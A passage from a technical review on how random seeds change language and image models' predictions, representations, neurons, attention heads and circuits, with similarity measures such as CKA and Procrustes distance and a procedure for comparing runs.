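Earlier work often compared runs by correlation, which can mislead. Two untrained networks both spread probability almost evenly over all tokens, so their predictions are nearly the same. But their tiny deviations from an even spread are random, so the correlation between their predictions is near zero.

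In PolyPythias, the KL divergence between seeds changed little for the first 16 steps. It then fell until about step 256, while the runs were learning how common each token is, and rose sharply between steps 256 and 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, it slowly fell again in the larger models, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Average prediction error decreased throughout, so the runs were improving even as they diverged between steps 256 and 2,000.

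At the end of training, runs agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the", but much less on rare tokens, nouns and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more than they had before training. Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds, including the faulty seed 3, so their result for the 410-million-parameter models may overstate how much normal runs disagree.

The overall differences between seeds are modest. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* put the gap between 410-million-parameter seeds at about 0.1 bits per byte. It also found that storing a finished model's weights with only 8 bits each, a common way to save memory, produced a median change of 0.44 bits per byte. The comparison is rough because the 8-bit figure comes from 50 popular models outside the PolyPythias suite. A small average can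 also hide large differences on a few kinds of input, which may be the ones a researcher cares about.

### How much of the spread is test-set noise

Runs can have different scores even if none of them is better overall. Suppose every run of an image classifier would get 94% of all possible photographs right, but each run makes mistakes on different ones. A limited test set will happen to include more of the photographs that some runs get wrong, so those runs will score lower. Keller Jordan argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that this accounts for nearly all the variation in scores between runs in standard image classification.

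Jordan tested whether some seeds produce better networks by splitting the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into two halves of 5,000. If some seeds do, the networks that do well on one half should also do well on the other. Among 60,000 fully trained networks, the best quarter on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the second. When Jordan cut training to four passes through the data, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, so these briefly trained networks did differ in quality.

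Jordan also derived a way to estimate the real differences. Let n be the number of test examples and εᵢ the share of runs that get example i wrong. If a run's mistakes on different examples are independent, like tosses of biased coins, the variance of the test error across runs is (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). Any variance beyond that is a sign of real differences in quality:

true variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

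For the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 percentage points. Independent mistakes alone would give 0.145, and the estimated true standard deviation was 0.033.

The same calculation gave very different results for two sizes of BERT, each of which Jordan fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases.

| Model | Observed standard deviation | Estimated true standard deviation | Share of variance that is real |
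|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.80% | 0.21% | about 7% |
| BERT-Large | 2.24% | 2.08% | about 86% |

Choosing the best of many BERT-Base runs would mostly mean picking the one that happened to suit the test questions. Some BERT-Large runs really were much worse than others, and retraining could produce a better model.

Test-set noise can't explain the results of McCoy and colleagues. If mistakes on different examples were independent, accuracy on n examples would have a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points for 100 examples. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs on subject-object swaps was 17 points.

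Jordan found that real differences between runs grow when the test data differ from the training data. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimated true standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Jordan doesn't know why this happens, but it fits the other evidence that runs differ more on unusual inputs.

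Other measures of quality need their own check. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often software could prove that small changes to an image would not alter a network's answer. For networks that read handwritten digits, results on two test sets had a correlation of at least 96.6% across seeds, so some seeds really did produce more robust networks. For networks trained on images of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 31.1%.

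Jordan's argument is about how accurate the runs are, and it depends on the runs making different mistakes. Two networks with the same true accuracy can still disagree on many inputs, as the pairs trained by Summers and Dinneen did on roughly one image in ten. Equal accuracy is therefore no evidence that a probe or SAE would find the same things in both networks.

### A procedure for comparing runs

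1. Write a test from outside the training distribution on which the plausible rules give different answers, such as sentences where the subject and the nearest noun differ in number. Keep the ordinary test as well, to confirm that the runs are equally accurate.

2. Test every run, at several checkpoints near the end of training. If a run's score keeps swinging, its final checkpoint is a poor summary of its behaviour.

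3. Plot one point per run before calculating a mean, and look for clusters and outliers. Three runs are rarely enough. If a fifth of a recipe's runs follow an unusual rule, three runs will miss it about half the time, and ten will miss it about 11% of the time. With dozens of runs, Hartigan's dip test can check whether the scores depart from a single peak by more than chance would explain. Zhao and colleagues used it on 80 runs.

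4. Split the test examples in half at random and see whether the same runs do well on both halves. If they don't, much of the spread is probably test-set noise. Compare individual answers too, because runs with the same total may disagree about many questions.

5. If there are clusters, report how many runs fall into each, and fit the probe or SAE to several runs from every cluster. For an outlier, check the training loss for spikes and give the results with and without that run.

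## Comparing whole representations between runs

Once a team knows which runs behave alike, it can compare their activations. Comparing neurons by number, such as checking whether neuron 12 responds to the same sentences in both runs, usually fails even if the runs compute exactly the same thing, because a neuron's number has no meaning outside its own run.

### Reordering and rotation

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with the weights into and out of them, doesn't change the network's output. The random initial weights determine which of the many possible neuron orders a run ends up with.

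Some representations can also be rotated. In a transformer, the layers pass information through a shared list of activations called the residual stream. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights to read from it, then adds its own result back. If we rotate the stream and rotate all these matrices to match, the model's predictions stay the same, as long as the weights have first absorbed any scaling from the model's normalisation steps. Neurons inside a layer can't be rotated this way, because a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, acts on each one separately. A rotation would mix their values before that step and change the result, so matching single neurons makes more sense inside a layer than in the residual stream.

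Suppose a representation has two neurons, and four inputs produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). In a second run, the same inputs produce these points rotated by 45 degrees: (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The rotation does not change any of the distances, so neighbouring points are still 1.41 apart and opposite points are still 2 apart. But the first neuron's values were 1, 0, −1, 0 in the first run and are 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71 in the second. The correlation between these two sets of values is 0.71, and no other pairing of neurons across the runs has a higher one.

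The second run contains all the information in the first. Adding its two neurons and dividing by 1.41 gives the first run's first neuron. A probe fitted to the first run would still misread the second, because its direction would be wrong for that run. The team studying model A therefore has to fit a new probe to each run, and it can't interpret the angle between two runs' probes until it has aligned the runs.

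### Three measures and what they ignore

Researchers avoid this problem with measures that compare how the inputs are arranged in activation space instead of comparing individual neurons. They give both runs the same n inputs and record the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron. They then subtract each column's mean from its entries. In the formulas below, ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of X's squared entries.

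Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) for comparing networks. For each run, CKA takes the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which is large if the run represents the two inputs in a similar way. It then measures how well the two runs' tables of dot products agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. In its most common form, this works out as

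CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of neurons in one run and a weighted sum in the other that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With p neurons in the smaller representation, the simplest summary is the average correlation:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

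Two variants of CCA are designed to keep unimportant directions from dominating the average correlation. SVCCA drops the smallest *principal components*, the directions along which the activations vary least, before CCA is applied. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to correlations whose directions account for more of the original activations.

*Orthogonal Procrustes distance* is the gap that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible (reflections also count as rotations here):

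d(X, Y) = min over R of ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 s(XᵀY)

Here s is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions. Researchers usually scale X and Y to have size 1 first, so the distance runs from 0 to 2.

All three measures treat the rotated points above as identical to the originals, but their results differ for other changes. The table compares a representation with an altered copy of itself in three cases. The second case uses the same four points but doubles every value of one neuron. In the third, the original has one strong direction with a variance of 10 and ten weak ones with a variance of 1 each, and the copy lacks all ten weak ones. For CCA and CKA, the distance is one minus the score.

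| Change | Mean CCA distance | CKA distance | Procrustes distance (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Double one of two neurons | 0 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Delete ten weak directions, which hold half the variance | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

CCA is unaffected by any stretching that a later layer could undo, and it gives weak directions as much weight as strong ones. CKA depends on the squares of the variances, so the strongest directions dominate it. Procrustes distance gives strong directions more weight than CCA does, but less than CKA.

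Kornblith and colleagues argue against ignoring stretching, even though the next layer can cancel it by adjusting its weights. They say that training is sensitive to scale, because gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first, and that runs from different seeds have similar large principal components. They also prove that a measure that ignores all stretching gives every representation the same score once there are at least as many neurons as inputs (assuming the inputs' activations are linearly independent). With 1,000 test sentences and a layer of 4,096 neurons, CCA would therefore give every pair of runs the same score.

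### Using the distance between seeds as a yardstick

A CKA distance of 0.05 is hard to interpret on its own, so it helps to compare it with the distance between two runs of the same training recipe.

Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures on ten image classifiers trained from different initial weights. For each layer in one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another network, which should be the layer at the same depth. CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for PWCCA and 1.4% for mean CCA, which is no better than guessing. On transformers, all the measures did clearly better than guessing, so CCA's failure on one architecture doesn't mean it will fail on others.

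Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how far apart the same layer was in BERT models pre-trained from different seeds, and used that distance as a threshold for judging differences between layers. Under PWCCA, layer 7 in one run was further from layer 7 in another run than from any other layer of its own network. CKA could distinguish the other run's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same network, and Procrustes distance could distinguish layers four or five apart.

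They then deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the reduced representation was further from the original than another seed's representation was. Before any deletion, a probe classified film reviews as positive or negative with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

| Measure | Components deleted before the distance exceeds the seed baseline | Probe accuracy at that point |
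|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

A change can be harmful even when the CKA distance it produces is smaller than the distance between seeds. The probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before the CKA distance exceeded the distance between seeds. PWCCA can have the opposite problem and make two ordinary runs look very different.

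Some differences between seeds affect behaviour, so it would also be wrong to treat them all as noise. Ding and colleagues tested whether runs that were further apart internally also differed more in what they could do. They used the 100 fine-tuned BERTs of McCoy and colleagues, whose accuracy on word-overlap sentences varied widely. They measured each run's distance from the best run, using activations on ordinary sentences only, and ranked the runs by this distance and by the gap in accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. Activations on ordinary text therefore held some information about how a run would behave on unusual text.

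This didn't work as well when the runs also differed in pre-training. With 100 smaller BERTs, made from ten pre-training seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds for each, the correlation was at most 0.24 on a test of antonyms and 0.12 on a test of numerical reasoning. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less in these runs, or that two sources of variation at once are harder to account for. Either way, a team can't replace the behavioural tests in the previous section with a similarity score.

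Later work has not produced a single best measure. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 measures on language, image and graph models. CKA ranked first for language but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) improved on earlier results in several of these tests, using versions of CKA and a related measure that compare inputs at several scales or combine several layers of a network.

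Three of the tests in *ReSi* check whether a measure can distinguish a change of recipe from a change of seed. In one, Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of five runs on data with artificial shortcuts, such as a marker that reveals the answer. The shortcuts were reliable for some groups and useless for others. Runs within a group should be more similar than runs from different groups, and a score of 1 means a measure ranks every pair correctly. For one set of image classifiers, CKA and Procrustes distance scored 1. For BERT models trained to classify film reviews, CKA scored 0.38 and Procrustes distance 0.43, while the best measures, which compare each input's nearest neighbours, reached 0.64. A real difference in what models learned can therefore be hard to distinguish from variation between seeds, even with measures that do well elsewhere.

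### Which parts of a representation vary

The seed affects some layers much more than others. In the image classifiers of Mehrer and colleagues, the first layers were very similar across runs, but similarity declined with depth to the 44% shared variance mentioned earlier. A later layer was often more similar to other layers in its own network than to the same layer in another network.

Most of the differences between networks were in how they represented individual photographs. The test set had ten categories of 100 photographs each. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category and compared only the distances between these averages, the networks shared 88% of the variance. The networks were less consistent when the averages were of randomly chosen photographs, so averaging alone didn't explain the result. The networks placed cats at broadly similar distances from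 dogs or trucks, but differed in which cat photographs they placed close together. This makes sense because the training objective rewards separating the categories but doesn't specify how to arrange the photographs within each one.

Kornblith and colleagues' networks had a similar architecture and used the same ten categories. In the last hidden layer, the representations from two runs shared about ten dimensions, which matches the number of categories.

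The size of the seed effect depends on how researchers measure distance. The 44% figure comes from a distance based on correlations between activation patterns. With straight-line distance, the shared variance in the same layer was 74%. Mehrer and colleagues warn, however, that this measure also reflects the overall strength of the activations, which can hide finer differences. The decline with depth appeared with every distance they tried.

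Dropout, at the best setting, raised the variance shared between runs in the last layer from 44% to 65%. In AlexNet, a larger network, agreement was lowest in one of the late layers, at 62%, and rose again to 84% in the layer just before the output. Agreement was highest after the first pass through the training data and fell with further training as the networks became more accurate.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, aligned the 25 MultiBERTs and found the same pattern across BERT's layers, with early layers generally varying less between seeds than later ones. Attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others, varied less than the representations.

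Ren and colleagues trained a neural network to align one representation with another, because a rotation or other linear map might miss a more complicated correspondence. They tested this by distorting real BERT representations with a random network of the same type, and their method recovered the original relationship far better than linear methods did. The test favours their method, which was built to undo that kind of distortion. More flexible alignment also removes more differences, including some that would affect a simple probe. If two runs match only after a complicated transformation, a probe may need to be equally complicated to find the same information in both.

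### Why the size of the initial weights can matter

Theory gives one reason why runs of some recipes share the same geometry and runs of others don't. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied networks that only multiply and add, with no step like ReLU. The first matrix of weights, W₁, turns an item such as "canary" into hidden activations, and the second, W₂, turns these into properties such as "can fly". The output depends only on the product W₂W₁, so the data determine the product but not the two matrices separately. The solutions have the form

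W₁ = Q √A Vᵀ and W₂ = U √A Q⁻¹

where U, A and V come from the data. Q can be any invertible matrix, and it cancels out when the network multiplies W₂ by W₁. It doesn't cancel out of the hidden layer. The dot products between the hidden activations for different items are

V √A QᵀQ √A Vᵀ

If Q is a rotation, QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so every run has the same similarity structure. If Q also stretches some directions, the similarity structure depends on the seed.

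Small initial weights lead to a Q that is close to a rotation. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, two runs that started from small weights had very different individual neurons but nearly identical tables of similarities between items. Two runs that started from large weights differed in both, although they had learned the same function. CKA would detect the difference between the second pair, but CCA would not, because stretching a representation doesn't change its CCA score.

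The result holds for linear networks but may not hold for transformers. Mehrer's networks, which used ReLU, diverged considerably. But the size of the initial weights is part of the training recipe, so the theory suggests that some recipes produce more consistent representations than others, and that researchers should remeasure the distance between seeds for each recipe.

### Random rotations in Pythia

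McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that separately trained transformers have essentially the same internal representation up to a random rotation. The evidence comes from a tiny model that checks brackets and from nine of the 70-million-parameter PolyPythias runs, which have a 512-dimensional residual stream.

McCann trained an SAE on one Pythia run and applied it unchanged to the others. From the third layer on, it reconstructed their activations less accurately than predicting the average activation would. McCann then used a single batch of text to find the best Procrustes rotation between each pair of runs. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance.

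The rotations looked random. For a rotation R in d dimensions, the distance from no rotation at all is

‖R − I‖ = √(2d − 2 trace(R))

where I is the identity matrix and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so with 512 dimensions the distance should be about √1024 = 32. The average across runs and layers was 31.99, and a more detailed comparison also found no difference from random rotations. Kornblith and colleagues had given a reason to expect this: if the distribution of initial weights has no preferred direction, gradient descent is as likely to arrive at one rotated version of a solution as another.

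But McCann also trained a separate SAE on each run and reports that their directions matched closely without any rotation. In the middle layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5 (1 means identical directions), and the average best match was 0.91–0.93. This result is hard to reconcile with the previous one. If the second run's features were randomly rotated copies of the first run's, the similarity between a feature and its copy would typically be within about 0.05 of zero. Even the best match among several thousand random directions in 512 dimensions would be below 0.2.

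McCann's explanation is that the directions an SAE uses to rebuild activations align between runs while the part that reads activations does not. That doesn't explain how those directions could stay the same when the activations have rotated. The SAEs may have started from the same random weights and barely changed during training. McCann trained them on only 256 sequences of 256 tokens, about 65,000 tokens, and doesn't report whether they shared initial weights or an analysis seed. If they did, their directions could match regardless of what the models had learned. Comparing each SAE with its own starting weights, and refitting the SAEs from different analysis seeds, would settle the question. Until someone does this, the 0.91–0.93 figure is poor evidence that the runs share features.

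The rotated SAE's success is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the bracket model, McCann fed an SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and it still explained 94–98% of the variance, compared with 98–99% for rotated activations from another run. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data with the right mean and covariance well, even if its features have no meaning there.

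In a more direct test, McCann checked whether each feature of the first run's SAE activated on the same text in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activations in the two runs was 0.01–0.08 before rotation and 0.25–0.44 afterwards, depending on the layer. At the best layer, about half the features had a correlation above 0.5. Rotation therefore accounts for much of the difference between these runs, but a large part remains. McCann didn't test models with billions of parameters.

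### Calibrating similarity scores

Similarity scores can also be high by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that making networks wider or deeper can raise the scores even when the representations have not become more alike. Wider networks have representations with more dimensions, which leaves more room for chance agreement when the set of inputs is limited. Depth has an effect because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so more layers give more chances of a high score.

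Their solution is to find out what score unrelated representations would get. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the procedure in these steps:

1. Calculate the similarity between every pair of layers and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the inputs for one network, so that its activations for one sentence line up with the other network's activations for a different sentence. Use the same shuffle for all its layers.
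3. Recalculate all the scores and again take the highest.
4. Repeat with many shuffles and find the score that only a small share of them exceed, such as 5%.
5. Set any real score at or below this threshold to zero, and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1.

Taking the highest score in step 3 is essential because it gives the shuffled data the same advantage as the real data. Gröger and colleagues used their calibration to test the claim that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on a common representation. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks' representations still matched in which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

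A similarity score also depends on the sample of inputs and neurons. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) treats similarity as a quantity estimated from a limited sample of both, and measures how much the estimate varies when the sample is smaller.

A score above the shuffled baseline shows that two networks have more in common than chance would produce. To claim that a dataset or training method changed the representation, a team also needs to know whether the networks are as similar as two runs of the same recipe, which requires retraining.

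### Comparing conditions with the seed baseline

If a team claims that two recipes lead to different representations, the difference between the recipes means little unless it exceeds the difference between seeds. The team with datasets A and B could train five runs on each and calculate

excess distance = D(A, B) − ½ [D(A, A) + D(B, B)]

where D(A, B) is the average distance between a run of A and a run of B, and the other two terms are the average distances between runs of the same recipe. Suppose the Procrustes distance averages 0.32 between recipes and 0.30 within them. The excess is only 0.02, so the choice of dataset has made little difference that this measure can detect. Reporting 0.32 alone would make the effect look much larger. The five runs of each recipe give 25 distances between recipes, but these aren't 25 independent results, because every run appears in five of them.

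Seeds can account for most of the variation in a study. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) tests whether a training objective can make representations of brain recordings from different subjects more alike. Between 57% and 69% of the variance in its representational measures came from the seed.

The same work shows why dividing a score by a baseline can mislead. As the training objective received more weight, the subjects' agreement fell from 0.153 to 0.135, but the estimated highest agreement possible fell further, so the gap between them shrank, which looked like progress. A team that reports an excess distance or a ratio should therefore also report the numbers used to calculate it.

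A difference can also exceed the variation between seeds and still be unreliable. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares image networks with human brain scans, using five seeds for each training method. In an early visual area, untrained networks matched the scans better than networks trained with the standard method by 0.031, while the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.006. In a later visual area, the standard networks scored higher for every seed. But the choice of images added much more uncertainty than the choice of seed, and the interval for the difference, which was 0.018 wide, included zero. A different set of images could have reversed the order, and training more seeds would not have ruled that out.

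## Testing whether neurons, attention heads and circuits recur

The measures in the previous section compare whole layers, but many findings concern particular parts, such as a neuron that responds to commas or a few attention heads that make verbs agree with their subjects. To check whether a part recurs in another run, researchers must first decide what counts as the same part. They can't match parts by index, because the order of neurons and heads within a layer is arbitrary.

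### What makes two components the same

Trott proposes five ways, or "axes", a component in one run can correspond to a component in another. For each axis, the table gives a possible claim about *previous-token heads*, attention heads that attend mainly to the token just before the current one.

| Axis | What has to match | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The job the component does | Every run has a head that passes on information about the preceding token |
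| Position | The layer, or the relative depth in the network | The head is always in layer 3, or always about halfway through |
| Development | When the component appears in training | The head appears after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relations | How the component interacts with others | The head supplies information to a particular kind of head in a later layer |
| Configuration | Its place in the space of weights or activations | The head's weights always lie in the same region |

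Heads from two training runs must at least do the same job to count as the same component, even if both are in layer 3. Knowing when a head usually appears and at what depth makes the finding more useful, because researchers then know which checkpoints to examine in a new run and have fewer layers to search.

In the work that Trott reviews, *induction heads*, which continue repeated sequences, match across models on four of the axes. If a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely next word. These heads exist in models of many sizes, form at similar times in training, tend to be at similar relative depths and depend on a previous-token head. Trott suggests looking for other recurring components among those whose function is as closely tied to predicting the next token. Components that researchers define by an abstract human concept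 may be less likely to recur.

### Neurons that respond to the same text

The strictest test is whether single neurons recur. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the Mistral project's small and medium GPT-2 runs. These neurons were in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention steps. For every neuron in one run, they recorded its activations over 100 million tokens of text and looked for the neuron in each other run whose activations correlated most strongly with those.

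With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation can be fairly high by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a baseline by randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other run, which is roughly the same as rotating the layer. The mixed layer contains much the same information, but its individual neurons are gone. They then calculated

excess correlation = average over the other runs of (best match among real neurons − best match among mixed neurons)

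and called a neuron *universal* if the result was above 0.5. If a neuron's best matches averaged 0.80 and its best matches in the mixed layers averaged 0.35, for example, its excess correlation would be 0.45 and it would just miss the threshold.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (a little over 1%) were universal, as were 1.26% in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 medium figure may be slightly low because one of the five runs has a known fault. A neuron's best match was usually about as good in one run as in another, with an average gap of only 0.049 between the closest and the most distant run, so a neuron that recurs in one other run tends to recur in all of them.

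The universal neurons are also unusual in being mostly inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that respond to one specific thing. Many have a clear interpretation. Some respond to a particular letter, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical text. A universal neuron's best match in the other run also tends to be at a similar depth.

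A neuron passes the test only if a single neuron in another run behaves like it, so the low percentages don't mean that 95% or more of what a network learns is peculiar to its seed. If one run splits between two neurons what another run handles with one, none of the three may pass, even though both runs contain the same information. The test can also overstate the overlap, because it lets two neurons in the first run match the same neuron in the second.

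In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed the five GPT-2 small runs through training, using 5 million tokens of text. Their results depend much more on the threshold they chose than on the stage of training.

| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | Universal at a threshold of 0.5 | Universal at a threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
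| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, so a statement like "5% of neurons are universal" means little without its threshold. Their figures also aren't directly comparable with those of Nandan and colleagues, who compared the reference run with one other run at a time, while Gurnee and colleagues averaged over all four before applying the threshold.

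More than 80% of the neurons that were universal a quarter of the way through training were still universal at a later checkpoint. In the last two layers, more than 90% were. Most of these neurons had therefore settled into their roles by the earlier checkpoint.

Nandan and colleagues also tested whether universal neurons matter by setting their outputs to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions changed substantially, with the largest effect in the first layer. Removing all the other neurons reportedly changed the predictions very little. This is hard to accept, because the other neurons make up about 95% of the total, and a language model without most of its feed-forward neurons would normally work badly. Until someone repeats the test with equal numbers of universal and ordinary neurons, it is only weak evidence that the model's predictions depend mostly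 on the universal ones.

### Heads that appear on schedule in different layers

An attention head is a larger unit than a neuron, and there are far fewer of them. Trott looked for previous-token heads in nine runs at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models read sentences from ten English stories, and Trott calculated how much of its attention each head gave to the preceding token:

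score of a head = average over tokens i of (attention from token i to token i − 1)

A score of 0.7 means the head gives 70% of its attention to the preceding token. For each run, Trott plotted the highest score of any head at 16 checkpoints.

The timing was very consistent. In every size of model, strong previous-token heads appeared around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. In a single curve fitted to all the runs, previous-token scores began to rise between steps 512 and 2,000, a narrow window in training that lasted 143,000 steps. In larger models, the scores began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher values.

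The curves from two runs of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. But any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, so a high correlation is only weak evidence that the runs developed alike. Even runs of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.95. The checkpoints are also sparse at the important moment, with none between steps 512 and 1,000, so the comparison could miss differences of a few hundred steps.

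The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, they tended to be in the middle layers. From one 14-million-parameter run, a researcher could predict when the heads would appear in the next, but not reliably in which layer.

Trott measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't establish what they do. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, for example, a head in one run of the 14-million-parameter model directed 76% of its attention from an ambiguous word, such as "lamb", to the word that settled its meaning, such as "marinated". But "marinated" came immediately before "lamb", so a head that always attends to the previous word would have done the same. The researchers therefore inserted words between the two, as in "tense kind of atmosphere", and also tried clues that were verbs. In this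 small model, the heads that had seemed to specialise in word meaning performed poorly after these changes. Disabling them made the model worse at telling meanings apart, so they contributed to the task even though they didn't specialise in it. To establish that such a head recurs, researchers would need to both vary the sentences and disable the head in every run.

### Subject-verb agreement in ten runs

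A circuit can serve the same function in different training runs even if all its parts are in different places. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement, the same ability that the team with models A and B studied, in ten runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. They paired sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors" with versions that had a plural subject. A model passed only if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability in both versions.

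The runs learned this at nearly the same time. At step 512, every run passed fewer than 2% of the pairs. By step 2,000, the median pass rate was 96.9%, with a range from 88.5% to 100%. The median was slightly lower, 91.7%, at the end of training.

To find the parts responsible, Yao and colleagues measured the *agreement gap*, G, which is the average log of how many times more probable the model makes the singular verb than the plural one when the subject is singular. They intervened on a head or a group of neurons in two ways. Replacing its activations with their average removes the information about number, while replacing them with the activations from the plural sentence supplies the wrong number. The two tests give

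necessity = (G − G after averaging) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after swapping) / (G − G for the plural sentence)

Suppose the gap is 3 for the singular sentence and −3 for the plural one. If replacing a head's output with its average reduces the gap from 3 to 1.5, the head's necessity is 50%. If swapping in its output from the plural sentence moves the gap from 3 to −1, its sufficiency is 4/6, or 67%. Yao and colleagues used the lower of the two as the head's score.

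They also ranked the feed-forward neurons at the subject by an estimate of how much each supports the correct verb, then counted how many of the top neurons had to act together to reach 50% on both tests. In the table, "L22 H11" means head 11 in layer 22, and the layers are numbered from 0 to 23.

| Run | Leading head at step 2,000 | Leading head at the end | Its score at the end | Neurons needed at the end |
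|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | L22 H11 | L22 H11 | 65.2% | 12 |
| Seed 1 | L19 H15 | L19 H15 | 80.7% | 6 |
| Seed 2 | L23 H10 | L21 H9 | 33.9% | 48 |
| Seed 3 (training fault) | L23 H11 | L23 H0 | 52.5% | 30 |
| Seed 4 (training fault) | L17 H8 | L22 H6 | 71.3% | 255 |
| Seed 5 | L20 H15 | L20 H15 | 87.6% | 29 |
| Seed 6 | L21 H6 | L22 H4 | 56.2% | 8 |
| Seed 7 | L17 H3 | L17 H3 | 50.9% | 14 |
| Seed 8 | L22 H7 | L16 H13 | 48.6% | 14 |
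| Seed 9 | L23 H1 | L16 H14 | 32.4% | 58 |

The leading head was always in the last third of the network, so its approximate position recurs, but the share of information about number it carries varies widely. It carries most of that information in seed 5 and about a third in seed 9. A researcher who examined only seed 5 might conclude that these models route agreement through a single head.

The circuits kept changing after the runs had learned the task. The leading attention head changed in six of the ten runs, and no run had the same top three heads at the end as at step 2,000. The number of neurons needed fell from several hundred at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 in the eight runs without faults. These counts are approximate because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and estimated the values in between. Estimation error could explain a difference as small as 12 versus 14, but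 not the range from 6 to 58.

Van der Wal and colleagues had flagged two runs, seeds 3 and 4, for sudden spikes in training loss. In both, the number of neurons needed jumped when the spike occurred. Seed 3 needed 12 neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end, and the two sets had no neurons in common. It had not become worse at choosing the right verb, so a behavioural test of that skill would have missed the change inside the network.

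Different parts may still carry out the same steps. Yao and colleagues cite a Pythia study by Tigges and colleagues, which found that a circuit's algorithm stayed the same through training while its components and size changed. Yao and colleagues also traced the steps in a larger Pythia model with one billion parameters. Ten neurons at the subject detect plurals, one head carries the information to the end of the phrase, and eight other neurons raise or lower the probability of each verb form. Replacing the activations of these parts with their average removed 78% of the agreement gap. These results come from a single run, so testing whether the algorithm also recurs would require checking for plural detectors and similar verb neurons in each of the ten smaller runs.

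### Why the size of a circuit can jump

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how many attention heads a model needs for a task, using the five GPT-2 small runs from the Mistral project. The task was to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the name that appears only once, and all five runs preferred it at least 98.9% of the time.

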